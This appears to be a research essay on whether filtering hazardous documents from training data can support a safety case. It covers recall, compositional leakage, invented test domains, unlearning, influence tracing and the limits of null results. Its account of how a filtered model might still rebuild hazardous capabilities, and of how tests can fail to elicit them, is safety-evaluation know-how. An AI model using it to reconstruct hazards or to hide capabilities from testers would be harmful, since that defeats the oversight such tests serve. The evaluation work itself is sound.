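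Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They looked for severe harm that had occurred without exceptional stealth, and found it in two software failures. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million. Both the update and the code had passed through ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything. These were accidents, so they don't show that a model could carry out a deliberate plan as easily, but they undermine the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

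A critic can challenge a claim about filtering in the same way, by finding one route to the hazardous knowledge through documents that the filter keeps. This would show that the target documents were not necessary. Failing to find a route is weaker evidence, because the critic may have overlooked one that a model would find. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, discussed below, lists a similar problem for inability arguments in general, namely that an AI system might use strategies with no human analogue.

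### Other sources of knowledge

Even if the corpus does not teach the capability, the deployed system may get it elsewhere. The previous section described two such sources: hazardous text in a prompt and web search results. A developer also has to consider everything that happens to the model after pretraining.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed material on computer security from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found this material in two later stages of training and removed it from both. One was mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Some of these tasks involved research into software vulnerabilities.

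Reinforcement learning poses a particular problem for an argument based on recall, because a model can discover a technique by trial and error even if no document describes it. A recall figure for the pretraining corpus doesn't cover reinforcement learning tasks, so the developer would need to review those as well as the documents. A task that seems harmless may reward the same skills as a hazardous one.

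The model may change again once it is in use. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing it by fine-tuning it on questions and answers related to the facts they removed. If it has relearned those facts, the developer can reset its memory or remove the facts again. The developer can do this only while it controls the weights. When anyone can download them, other people can train the model on whatever they like, and the developer can't check the result or undo it. Filtering appeals to developers of downloadable models partly because users can easily strip out other safeguards, but later sources of knowledge are also hardest to rule out for these models.

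The developer can avoid some of these objections by limiting the claim to what the model can supply from its own weights. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found that the case did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Whether the conclusion of an argument about filtering is true could depend on which is meant. A claim about the weights alone may be correct but of little use to someone deciding whether to release a product with web search.

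The reviewers also recommended that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and justify the period. They noted that the developer was actively trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the system safe. A safety claim based on filtering can likewise stop being true as models get better at reasoning. A developer could train two successive models on the same filtered corpus, with an identical recall figure for both, and only the second might be able to work out the missing knowledge.

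### Combining the premises

The argument also has a gap, because the missed documents and the documents outside the target class might teach the capability together even if neither group can teach it alone. Suppose a few missed documents give only the exact temperature for making the invented alloy, and the textbooks explain the metallurgy but not the temperature. A model trained on both might be able to write the recipe. If a model were trained only on the textbooks, a user could supply the temperature in the prompt.

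To close the gap, the developer should replace the two premises with the claim that the remaining corpus as a whole cannot teach the capability. The claim about other sources should likewise cover what a user could add to the model's existing knowledge. Recall is only part of the evidence for the new claim, relevant because it limits how much missed material is available to combine with the rest.

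Goemans and colleagues note that the claims in their safety case template are all-or-nothing, and suggest that developers might instead give each claim a probability and carry it through the argument. The invented example below uses the original premises for simplicity, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Initial probability | After improving the filter |
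|---|---:|---:|
| The recall estimate is sound | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The missed documents are too few | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Harmless documents cannot teach the capability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The system has no other source | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four are true | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Even perfect recall, known with certainty, raises the total only to 0.72, because it doesn't make the last two premises any more likely. The model might lack the capability even if one of the premises is false, for instance because it is too weak to use what it has read. The totals therefore measure how much support this argument gives, and the actual probability that the capability is absent could be higher. Nobody has a reliable way to choose such numbers for a real model, but writing them down would show where a developer's confidence comes from.

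### Three positions on recall as evidence

One could argue that recall has no bearing on whether a capability is absent, because users deal with the finished model and so only tests of that model matter. On this view, if the model lacks the knowledge, it makes no difference whether the cause was a filter, a small number of parameters or luck.

The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues is close to this position in practice, although it concerns cyberattacks and does not argue against filtering. Evaluators compare a system's results on test tasks with those of people at different skill levels. They are supposed to bring out the system's abilities with better prompts, web browsers, supporting software and fine-tuning until further effort yields little improvement. The evidence that a system lacks a skill comes from its performance on the tasks rather than from its training data.

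This position is too strict, because tests and filters fail for different reasons. A test covers only the questions that someone thought to ask, while recall is an average over the whole target class, including facts that no question covers. Tests can also fail to bring out what a model knows. Clymer and colleagues list several ways this can happen even with fine-tuning: there may be too few examples, the optimisation may fail, or the model may be able to do the task by a method that the examples don't demonstrate. If a document was never in the corpus, the model learned nothing from it that a test could miss. A low test score is therefore more convincing when the developer also has a good, separately measured recall figure.

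In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a broader case against relying on tests of the finished system. They compare AI systems with aircraft. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. By this reasoning, a developer should document how it chose and filtered its training data, and recall would belong in that record.

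However, the paper does not treat such decisions as proof of absence. In an example about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, it attributes the capabilities to relevant information in the pretraining data, which "cannot be completely designed out" because there is so much of it. The developer then adds other safeguards and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This fits a second position, that recall supports a claim of absence only when combined with tests of the model and other evidence.

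Clymer and colleagues also come close to the second position. They classify filtering and unlearning under control arguments instead of inability arguments. They conclude that developers must combine removing knowledge with other arguments, because removing general skills, such as persuasion, might be impossible without damaging the model's reasoning.

Later work on safety cases gives developers more reason to combine arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) starts from Google DeepMind's inability case and builds a new safety case that relies more on control measures, such as human oversight. It finds that many of the possible objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", but matter less when other safeguards are in place. It also finds a strong case for dropping the inability part altogether. That would go too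 far for filtering, at least when a developer publishes the weights, because control measures such as monitoring do not work on a copy that someone else runs.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes refusal among the internal behaviours that can support a claim that a system is "not capable" of harm. Readers of a safety case therefore need to check whether "not capable" means that the knowledge is missing or that training has suppressed its use, because a good recall figure is evidence only that the knowledge is missing.

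A third position is that recall can provide most of the evidence for absence when the missing knowledge is arbitrary, so that nothing else in the corpus implies it. Clymer and colleagues' point that certain plans depend on specific facts gives this some support. Their example is a cyberattack that may be impossible without some knowledge of the server's operating system. But they do not discuss recall figures or exempt such cases from the need for other arguments.

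Suppose the alloy's exact melting temperature appears in 12 documents, all of which belong to the target class. With 99% recall and independent mistakes, the filter has about an 11% chance of missing at least one of them and about a 0.6% chance of missing two or more. If the model needs around ten exposures, it has almost no chance of learning the temperature. But if the 12 documents are copies of the same text, there is a 1% chance that the filter misses all of them. A developer could reduce that risk by searching the corpus for the number, which is practical for an exact value but not for an idea that people can express in many ways.

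This argument works well for a single value but less well for a whole capability, because few capabilities depend on one arbitrary fact that has no substitute. Recall does not help to show that nearby temperatures would fail or that no other alloy would do. Even for a single value, a test is worthwhile because asking the model for the temperature is easy, and a correct answer would immediately reveal a mistake in the estimate.

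The second position is therefore the most defensible for most hazardous knowledge, and the third is reasonable in exceptional cases where a capability depends on a few arbitrary facts. In both positions, recall is useful mainly because it limits what the model could have learned directly from the target class.

### How Moonshot described its filter

Moonshot's announcement shows the difference between claiming that a filter reduced a capability and claiming that the capability is absent. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November. It said it aimed not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

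This claim is about how the model compares with others. It could be true of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, if another model is better. It also becomes more likely to be true as other developers' models improve.

As evidence, Moonshot compared two models on its internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, a substantial change for anyone who needs an attack to work reliably. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the results.

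The remaining ability could have come from documents that the filter missed, from general programming knowledge or from practice on other tasks during reinforcement learning. Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, which plausibly account for much of the score, but the comparison cannot separate these causes. The experiments on exposures also cannot show how much a few missed documents might have contributed. Moonshot places K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, which makes it about 70,000 times as large as the models that Lu and Zhang trained on web text.

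The model's score of 81% is direct evidence that it can often do what the test measures, so Moonshot could not have used the filter to argue that the capability was absent, whatever the filter's recall. High recall would only make it more likely that the model had learned the capability from something other than the documents Moonshot set out to remove.

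## Measuring leakage through combination

Moonshot's two scores indicate that its measures removed part of the model's hacking ability, but they don't show where the rest came from. To measure compositional leakage, a developer needs to find out how much ability remains after filtering and then run experiments that separate the causes.

### The leakage ratio

The leakage ratio compares a filtered model with its unfiltered twin, a model trained the same way on the unfiltered corpus. It is the share of the twin's lead over guessing that the filtered model keeps:

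leakage ratio = (filtered score − chance) / (unfiltered twin's score − chance)

A ratio of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing, and 1 means that filtering made no difference to the score. Chen and colleagues used the same formula to compare their filters. For their WMDP scores, it gives

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

If the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points per score is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 0.78.

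The interval is wider when the test is short or the twin's lead over chance is small. With the answer options hidden, the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained with the two-stage filter throughout scored 25.7% and its twin scored 36.3%, a ratio of 0.06. With 1,076 questions, sampling error gives an interval from below zero to about 0.29, so a model that seems to be guessing may have kept more than a quarter of the lead. With the options shown, the ratio for the same two models is 0.57, but shortcuts help on this version of the test. "Chance" should therefore be the score of a model that knows nothing about the subject, rather than a flat 25%.

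The ratio also doesn't show how many questions the filtered model answers correctly. A filtered model that scores 40% when its twin scores 70% has a ratio of 0.33, half of Anthropic's figure, but it answers far more questions correctly than Anthropic's filtered model. Developers should publish both scores along with the ratio.

### Separating missed documents from the rest of the corpus

A ratio of 0.67 does not show whether the model learned the answers from missed documents or worked them out from textbooks. Transfer and badly written questions can also raise the ratio.

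In some domains, researchers can control exactly how many target examples remain. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of chess games. They left every move in the text but trained the models to predict only a fraction f of the replies to check. They then measured the odds that a model would choose a legal escape over a move that left its king in danger. To separate this skill from general progress, they compared models that predicted the rest of the text equally well. The odds followed a simple mixture:

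odds(f) = f × odds(all replies) + (1 − f) × odds(no replies)

The last term represents what a model learns about escaping check from everything else. Marosi and Antal call this contribution corpus support, written τ, and measure it relative to what the skill's own examples add. A model then has the following share of a fully trained model's odds:

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Corpus support in the small chess models was about 0.15 early in training and 0.015 later. Early on, 13.9% of the skill survives if 1% of the examples remain, and 13.0% survives if none remain. Removing the last examples would make little difference at that stage, because nearly all of the surviving skill comes from other positions. Later in training, the figures are 2.5% and 1.5%, so the remaining examples account for about two-fifths of the surviving skill.

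The formula predicted the odds in 15 intermediate models with a typical error of about 4%, using only results from the models trained on all of the replies and on none of them. It did much worse for most other skills. For matching brackets in an artificial language, the typical error was more than a factor of five. Nobody has established that the formula holds for scientific knowledge, so a developer could use it for a first estimate but not as a substitute for an experiment.

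The chess experiments also included a document filter with perfect recall. Some models were trained only on games without a check, which the researchers confirmed by replaying the training data. When a game reached its first check, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. They had learned much of what makes a good reply from positions without a check.

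However, ranking the legal replies is only part of the skill. A model that received replies to check as input but was never trained to predict them gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. The first model had evidently learned a good deal about chess, but not that a player must respond to check. A test that offered only legal replies would have made it look almost fully competent.

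### Removing suspected ingredients

For a real subject, a developer can train another model with both the target class and the suspected ingredients removed from the training data. In the family tree example, this would mean deleting the parish register. The developer also needs a control model trained with the same amount of randomly chosen science text removed, since removing any science may lower the score.

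Suppose the unfiltered twin scores 45%, the filtered model 35%, the model without the ingredients 29% and the control 34%. The leakage ratios for the last three are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.45. Removing the ingredients lowered the ratio by 0.25 more than removing random text did, which is good evidence that those documents contributed to the leakage. The difference does not show that the model connected them through a chain of reasoning, because they might have improved its guesses in some other way.

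Marosi and Antal ran a similar comparison with chess. They stopped training on related positions, in which the king was not in check but an otherwise legal move would have exposed it to check. This reduced corpus support by 63%. Removing randomly chosen groups of positions from training reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number removed.

If removing the ingredient documents makes no difference, the experts may have chosen the wrong ones, or the leakage may come from hazardous documents that were missed. The model may also be able to reach the same conclusion from other documents, as a genealogist might use a family Bible in place of a parish register. In that case, the experiment would fail to detect a combination that really occurs.

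The contributions need not sum to the total either. If a capability needs both missed documents and textbooks, as the alloy recipe might, removing either group could eliminate it, and each group would then appear to account for the whole capability.

A developer can investigate the effect of target documents that the filter missed by restoring known ones to the training data. Models trained with 3%, 1% and 0.3% of the target class restored would give a curve of test score against the share restored, which the developer could extend towards zero. If the curve still ends well above chance, something other than the restored documents supports the score. But the training data also contains an unknown number of target documents that the filter missed, so the point with no target documents lies somewhat beyond zero on the curve.

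Both designs are expensive because every version is a new pretraining run. The usual pair takes two runs, and adding a model without the ingredients and a control brings the total to four. Smaller models would cost less, and some effects of withholding data carry over to larger ones. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict, with only a small error, how far partial withholding would delay several skills in 7-billion-parameter models. They have not shown that the ability to combine documents is equally predictable.

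### Planting an invented domain

Researchers can avoid the problem of missed documents by inventing the subject. Suppose they make up a mineral called tarnel and scatter three facts about it through a corpus of ordinary text:

- Tarnel is a kind of oskite.
- Every oskite contains brennium.
- Brennium makes a mineral glow green under ultraviolet light.

Each fact appears only in its own documents, such as a museum catalogue, a chemistry lesson and a collector's letter. Together, the facts imply that tarnel glows green. The researchers wrote every document about tarnel and know that none states this conclusion, so recall is exactly 100%.

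The researchers generate 1,200 minerals for each condition, because one is not enough for a reliable score. Each mineral has its own chain of k facts, where k is two, three or four. They choose its colour at random from four, so neither its name nor general knowledge gives a hint. They also vary how many documents contain each fact, how large the model is and whether it may write out its reasoning.

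The researchers train each model on three versions of the corpus. The first has only the premises. The second, used for the twin, adds 100 documents stating each conclusion. The third leaves out one premise from every chain. A model trained on the third should score 25%, and a higher score would indicate an unintended clue.

The models also have to answer questions about the single facts, because a model can't combine facts that it never learned. If it knows each fact with probability p and always combines the facts it knows, its expected score on a four-option test is

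p^k + (1 − p^k) × 0.25

The following results are invented for illustration. The last column is for written reasoning and assumes that the twin scores 95% in every row.

| Facts needed (k) | Documents per fact | Single facts known | Score if always combined | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Leakage ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 | 30% | 32% | 25% | 29% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 100 | 90% | 86% | 27% | 80% | 0.79 |
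| 3 | 100 | 90% | 80% | 25% | 68% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 100 | 90% | 74% | 26% | 55% | 0.43 |

The ratio in the top row is very low mainly because the model did not learn the premises. In the other rows, it learned them and could usually combine them when it reasoned in writing. A developer who tested only immediate answers would have concluded there was no leakage.

Real experiments have run into the same difficulty with single facts. In one version of the corpus that Karmim and colleagues built, extra text about some people crowded out the biographies of others, and the models' recall of single facts about those others fell to 40%. The models' failure to answer two-step questions in that version is therefore partly a failure of memory. In other versions, the models knew nearly all the facts and still failed. The phrasing of the planted documents also matters, so Balesni and colleagues wrote each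 question and answer in 30 ways to help their models learn the facts instead of particular sentences.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of facts that models had to combine to answer a question. They trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of 500 invented people connected by 20 kinds of relationship, and on practice questions that required two, three or four facts. The models then had to answer new questions immediately. The table gives their accuracy with different numbers of practice questions, where 1× is about 20,000.

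| Facts needed | 1× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× | 100× |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 99.9% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 94.6% | 100% | – | – |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 100% |

Accuracy jumps abruptly as practice increases. With 50 times the basic amount of practice, the models could hardly combine four facts, but with 100 times they did so with perfect accuracy. A planted-domain test should therefore cover a range of conditions, because a failure at one setting is poor evidence about the next.

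The main obstacle was the number of possible combinations of relationships. When the researchers allowed only one relationship for each of the first two steps, the models learned to answer four-fact questions with the basic amount of training. Real documents about a subject may reuse a few relationships, which would make their facts easier to combine than the number of steps suggests.

A positive result in a planted domain shows that the model combined documents, because it had nothing else to learn from, but it does not show that the model would do so for a hazardous subject. A negative result applies only to chains of the tested length, with the tested amount of repetition and prompting. Getting either result takes fairly little compute with small models. Chains of different lengths can share a corpus, so three model sizes and three versions of the corpus require only nine training runs,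 and testing with written reasoning requires no extra training.

A developer could also plant such documents in the corpus of a model it was going to train anyway, which would measure combination at full scale without another pretraining run. The developer would have no separate twin, but could state the conclusion outright for some minerals and use those for comparison. However, seeing both premises and conclusions for some minerals might teach the model to combine facts about the others.

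### Mapping derivations

Experts could instead start from real test questions and map how someone might work out each answer from the documents that the filter keeps. They would then grade each question by the number of steps in the shortest derivation they found. Some answers follow from two facts, while others need five. Arbitrary answers, such as an exact measured value, can't be derived.

The developer then calculates a separate leakage ratio for each grade. Ratios of 0.6 for two-step questions, 0.2 for five-step questions and zero for arbitrary ones would suggest combination, because leakage is highest where the derivation is shortest. If the model also does well on arbitrary questions, it has probably read the answers in documents that the filter missed. A ratio that is equally low in every grade is some evidence against combination, provided that the experts graded the questions correctly.

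This design requires no pretraining beyond the filtered model and its twin, so most of the added work is expert labour. Several experts should map the same questions independently because people miss routes, as the doctoral students found when they compared their ratings with those of Wei and colleagues' model. A model may also take a route that no expert considered. Easier questions may have shorter derivations and better-known answers, so the developer should compare questions whose answers appeared equally often in the unfiltered corpus.

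### Tracing answers to training documents

An influence function estimates how much a model's output would change if its developer removed a training document or gave it more weight. When the filtered model answers a hazardous question correctly, the developer could rank the training documents by their estimated influence on the answer and have experts read those at the top. A document that states the answer would point to a gap in the filter. If the top documents are harmless and each supplies a different premise, the model has probably combined them.

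This is likely to work better for finding missed documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models relied more on specific, infrequent documents when answering factual questions. When reasoning, they relied less on any individual document, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type because they conveyed a general procedure. Two documents might still stand out if a model joined the parish register to the school form, but a derivation from general science might draw slightly on thousands.

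The search usually covers only part of the corpus. If it covers a random 1%, it has a one in 10,000 chance of including a given pair of documents. Redundancy is also a problem, as it is for a support closure, because two documents that contain the same fact may both have low scores.

*Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on small models, found that interactions between training examples mattered considerably, even for language patterns chosen because they seemed to depend on specific examples. The study used only one random seed for training, and influence estimates are sensitive to the seed, so an influence that is clear in one model might not appear in another trained on the same data.

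Checking an influence estimate exactly would require removing the document and retraining the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effects of changing the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search performs better than gradient-based influence methods in some comparisons and worse in others. Failing to find influential premises is therefore very weak evidence that no combination occurred. Influence methods are more useful for identifying documents that may have contributed, which the developer can then remove in a new training run. Chen and colleagues proposed similar future work, using influence functions to find the training examples that contribute most to hazardous test scores.

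### Re-derivation trials

Researchers could remove a result from a model and test whether the model can derive it again, instead of looking for the sources of an answer. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes this as a way to test whether language models can produce new scientific knowledge, but it reports no experiments.

Researchers first choose a result T and identify its forget-closure, which is everything that leads to T. This includes direct statements and proofs of T, paraphrases, intermediate results that imply it, longer chains of reasoning from which a model could reconstruct it, and other formulations with the same answer. A forget-closure runs in the opposite direction from a deductive closure, which contains all the consequences of a set of facts.

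The researchers then use unlearning to remove the whole forget-closure from a model. They check for remaining traces with rephrased and multi-step questions, examine the model's internal activity, and test whether a little more training restores the knowledge. If the model passes these checks, they give it basic axioms and tools and ask it to derive T. Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem, because proof-checking software can verify the answer. Another suggested target is an efficient method for finding one string of text inside another, which researchers can check with hidden test cases. They would record how often the model succeeded and whether it had kept its unrelated abilities.

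The definition leaves researchers to decide what to remove. The axioms jointly imply the theorem, so a forget-closure that contained everything leading to T would include the axioms, and the model would have nothing to start from. Yang excludes the permitted axioms by stipulation. But a proof can pass through hundreds of intermediate results, and researchers still have to decide which are building blocks and which are basic knowledge. If they remove too little, the model only has to fill in one obvious step, but removing too much may make it fail at a derivation that a filtered model could easily complete.

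The proposal also needs changing before it can measure how well a model joins separate facts. The forget-closure of the grandmother fact contains the parish register and the school form, and no axiom says who Anna's son was. A model that still named Anna after losing both records could only have retained the answer or guessed it. To measure compositional leakage, researchers would have to remove the statements in the target class and keep the premises.

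Removing knowledge from a model is also difficult. For *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote eight questions about each of several hundred published claims and split them into two differently worded sets. They used the first set for unlearning and tested the model on both. In one experiment with an OLMo model, the share of exact answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the first set but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the second, so the method had mostly suppressed answers to particular wordings.

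Some methods did affect both sets on a Llama model. For medical claims, the share of exact answers fell from 71.9% to 26.7% on the set used for unlearning and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the other. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%. A model damaged this much might fail to derive a theorem for reasons unrelated to the missing knowledge.

An unlearned model also differs from one that never learned the subject. Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent to remove king safety from trained chess models, then resumed ordinary training on data without any replies to check. Within 12 training steps, the models preferred legal escapes with a probability of 81–91%, while models that had never trained on such replies hardly changed. An unlearned model that appears to re-derive knowledge could therefore be recovering what it learned before.

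Running the trial on a filtered model avoids this. A date-limited model would too, although existing ones are too weak for most derivations. A verified success would be strong evidence that the model can rebuild the result, as long as no document containing it remained in the training data. A failure would mean only that the model didn't rebuild the result with the tools, prompts and number of attempts that the researchers allowed. The unlearning version takes much less compute because it needs no new pretraining run, but its results are harder to trust.

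### Telling memory from reasoning

All these designs are easier to interpret if researchers can tell whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model retrieves wording it has seen, from comprehension, in which it can use what it learned when the wording changes. Both can produce correct answers without reasoning.

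Researchers can edit a question to look for signs of whether a model is reasoning or repeating a memorised answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two kinds of edit to mathematical problems. The first is a small change that alters the meaning. A model that reasons should then change its answer, while one that has memorised the problem may repeat the old answer. The second is a paraphrase, which should leave a reasoning model's answer unchanged but may cause errors in a model that depends on familiar wording.

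*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models this way, using original and altered riddles. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. Each standard deviation of additional memorisation multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on originals and 0.76 on altered versions. A model that would otherwise succeed half the time would then solve about 59% of originals and 43% of altered versions.

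A researcher could ask what colour tarnel would glow if brennium made minerals glow red. A model that works from the premises should answer red, while one that has memorised the colour might still answer green. But mentioning brennium reveals one of the steps, so a correct answer shows that the model can derive the colour with that hint, not that it derived the colour when it answered the original question.

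The test can also lead researchers to mistake leakage for memory. The models in *Connecting the Dots* probably worked out the hidden values during training. A model that does this stores the conclusion and later recalls it like any other fact, so it may fail an altered question even though no document stated the answer. Researchers would know that the fact came from combination if they had planted the domain, but with a real corpus they could easily and wrongly conclude that they had missed a document stating it.

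The results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that written reasoning creates the opposite risk, that recall is mistaken for leakage. The risk may be greatest for facts that still appear a few times in the training data after filtering. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3.

### What a null result rules out

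Suppose a filtered model scores exactly 25% on 1,200 four-option questions. The standard error at chance is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,200) = 0.0125

or 1.25 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 22.5% to 27.5%. A model that knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 25% + 75% × s. A score of 27.5% would therefore mean knowing about 3.3% of the answers, or 40 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting leakage with a conventional significance test, the developer would need the model to know about 56.

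An average score can also hide knowledge of one decisive item. If the model learns the answer to a single question that it would otherwise guess, its expected score rises by 0.75 / 1,200, or about 0.06 percentage points. This is too small to notice, but the question might concern the only step that a user could not find elsewhere. Testing each item separately does not easily solve this, because 1,200 tests at a 5% significance level would produce about 60 false alarms if the model knew nothing.

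Experts should identify the few items that matter most and test them repeatedly with open-ended questions that a model can't answer by luck. If the model fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound p on its success rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is about 3/n, so 300 failures in a row give 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 1%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts a user can make and whether they can recognise a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and testers would need to see roughly 58,000 failures in a row to establish this. Users who can't tell good answers from bad ones get much less from a rare success.

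The bound applies only to the kind of trial performed. Repeating one prompt 300 times establishes little about other prompts, and failures on several similar prompts are not really independent. Results also vary between training runs. Marosi and Antal withheld most of the training signal about national capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point and data order. The effects on the odds of a correct answer typically differed by about 36% between the two models. A test of one filtered model is therefore weaker evidence about the filter than about that model.

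### Weak elicitation

A null result may also mean that the testers failed to elicit information the model has learned. Even when testers use varied prompts, written reasoning and fine-tuning, a model can score near chance and still be very close to acquiring the capability.

Marosi and Antal measured this closeness by returning the withheld training signal and counting how much data the model needed. Among models that still scored near their minimum on a skill, using the score to predict which would need less data ordered 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Predictions based on how well an equally advanced model performed with the skill's examples ordered 85% correctly. This is another reason to train an unfiltered twin, which can show how close the filtered model is to learning the skill even when the filtered model's own score can't.

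A model that is good at language learns many things quickly, so fast learning alone is not evidence of leakage. The researchers therefore compared the real skill with a scrambled version that was about equally hard to learn from scratch. The same partly trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as to learn the real one. This means the advantage was largely specific to the real skill, and that the rest of the corpus had prepared the models for it. A developer could make the same comparison with planted minerals by teaching one copy of the model their true colours and another copy shuffled colours. If the true colours were faster to learn, the model had already partly inferred them, even if its original answers were no better than chance.

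### Easier and harder proxies

A stand-in can be easier or harder to derive than the real hazard. Tarnel's colour follows from three clear sentences, while a real method may depend on papers that contradict one another, so the planted test is too easy in this respect. It may also be too hard, because nothing else in the corpus mentions oskites and models connect new facts more easily to familiar ones. A test of names and dates would understate leakage because these are arbitrary, and a test of general principles would overstate it.

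Marosi and Antal's results show how much the choice of stand-in can matter. Chess models that had never seen a check still ranked the legal replies to one almost as well as fully trained models did. When the researchers withheld the digits that close rings in written chemical structures, the model gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004. Someone who tested only chess would have concluded that a great deal leaks, while someone who tested only the chemical notation would have concluded that almost nothing does. Yet two training steps after the digits returned to the training data, the probability of the correct digit had risen to 0.36.

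A developer should therefore use several stand-ins and match them to the hazard as closely as possible, particularly in the number of steps and how often each premise appears. Experts would have to study the real derivation privately to judge the match.

### Results that expire

A measurement of leakage applies to one model at one time. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, the amount of data needed to regain a withheld skill fell as models improved at everything else. One 7-billion-parameter model had made little general progress when the training signal about capitals returned, and it did not reach the target accuracy. At the last stage tested, two models of this size needed only 1.8% and 1.1% of the data they would have needed from scratch.

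The same team filtered documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of their usual share. The resulting model's code compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for its twin. After further training on the unfiltered corpus, equal to 13% of the model's training tokens, the rates were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for its twin. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had resisted further training on hazardous text, but that training was only about 0.055% of their pretraining tokens. The two results are compatible because the amounts of further training differed so much, so developers who claim that a model resists further training should report how much they tested.

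Each result should come with the model version, the date, the prompts and the training allowed. The developer should repeat the measurement when any of these changes, especially when a new model reasons better. Planted domains make this convenient because researchers can reuse the design, but they need new names and colours each time. If the old documents or answers have appeared online, a later model might have been trained on the conclusion it was supposed to infer.

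### Derivation maps as hazardous documents

A derivation map for tarnel is harmless, but one for a real hazard would list the necessary documents in order and mark the steps that people find difficult. Government reviewers removed this kind of selection from the report on the Nth Country Experiment. Such a map would save a malicious reader most of the search, and a list of suspected ingredients or of the most influential documents could do the same.

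Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing only the number of questions and the scores for each grade. Experts could record how many steps an answer takes without writing the steps down, although this would make their judgements harder to check. Dividing a map among several experts limits what any one of them knows, but someone must still verify that the pieces fit together. The developer should keep the full map out of future training data, since a model could learn the derivation from that one document.

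Secrecy makes a reassuring result less convincing, because outsiders can't check whether the developer overlooked an obvious route or chose easy questions. An independent reviewer could examine the map under controlled access and publish a judgement of its quality. The developer could also publish the complete method for a planted domain, with every document and answer, so that others could find mistakes before anyone applied it to a real hazard.
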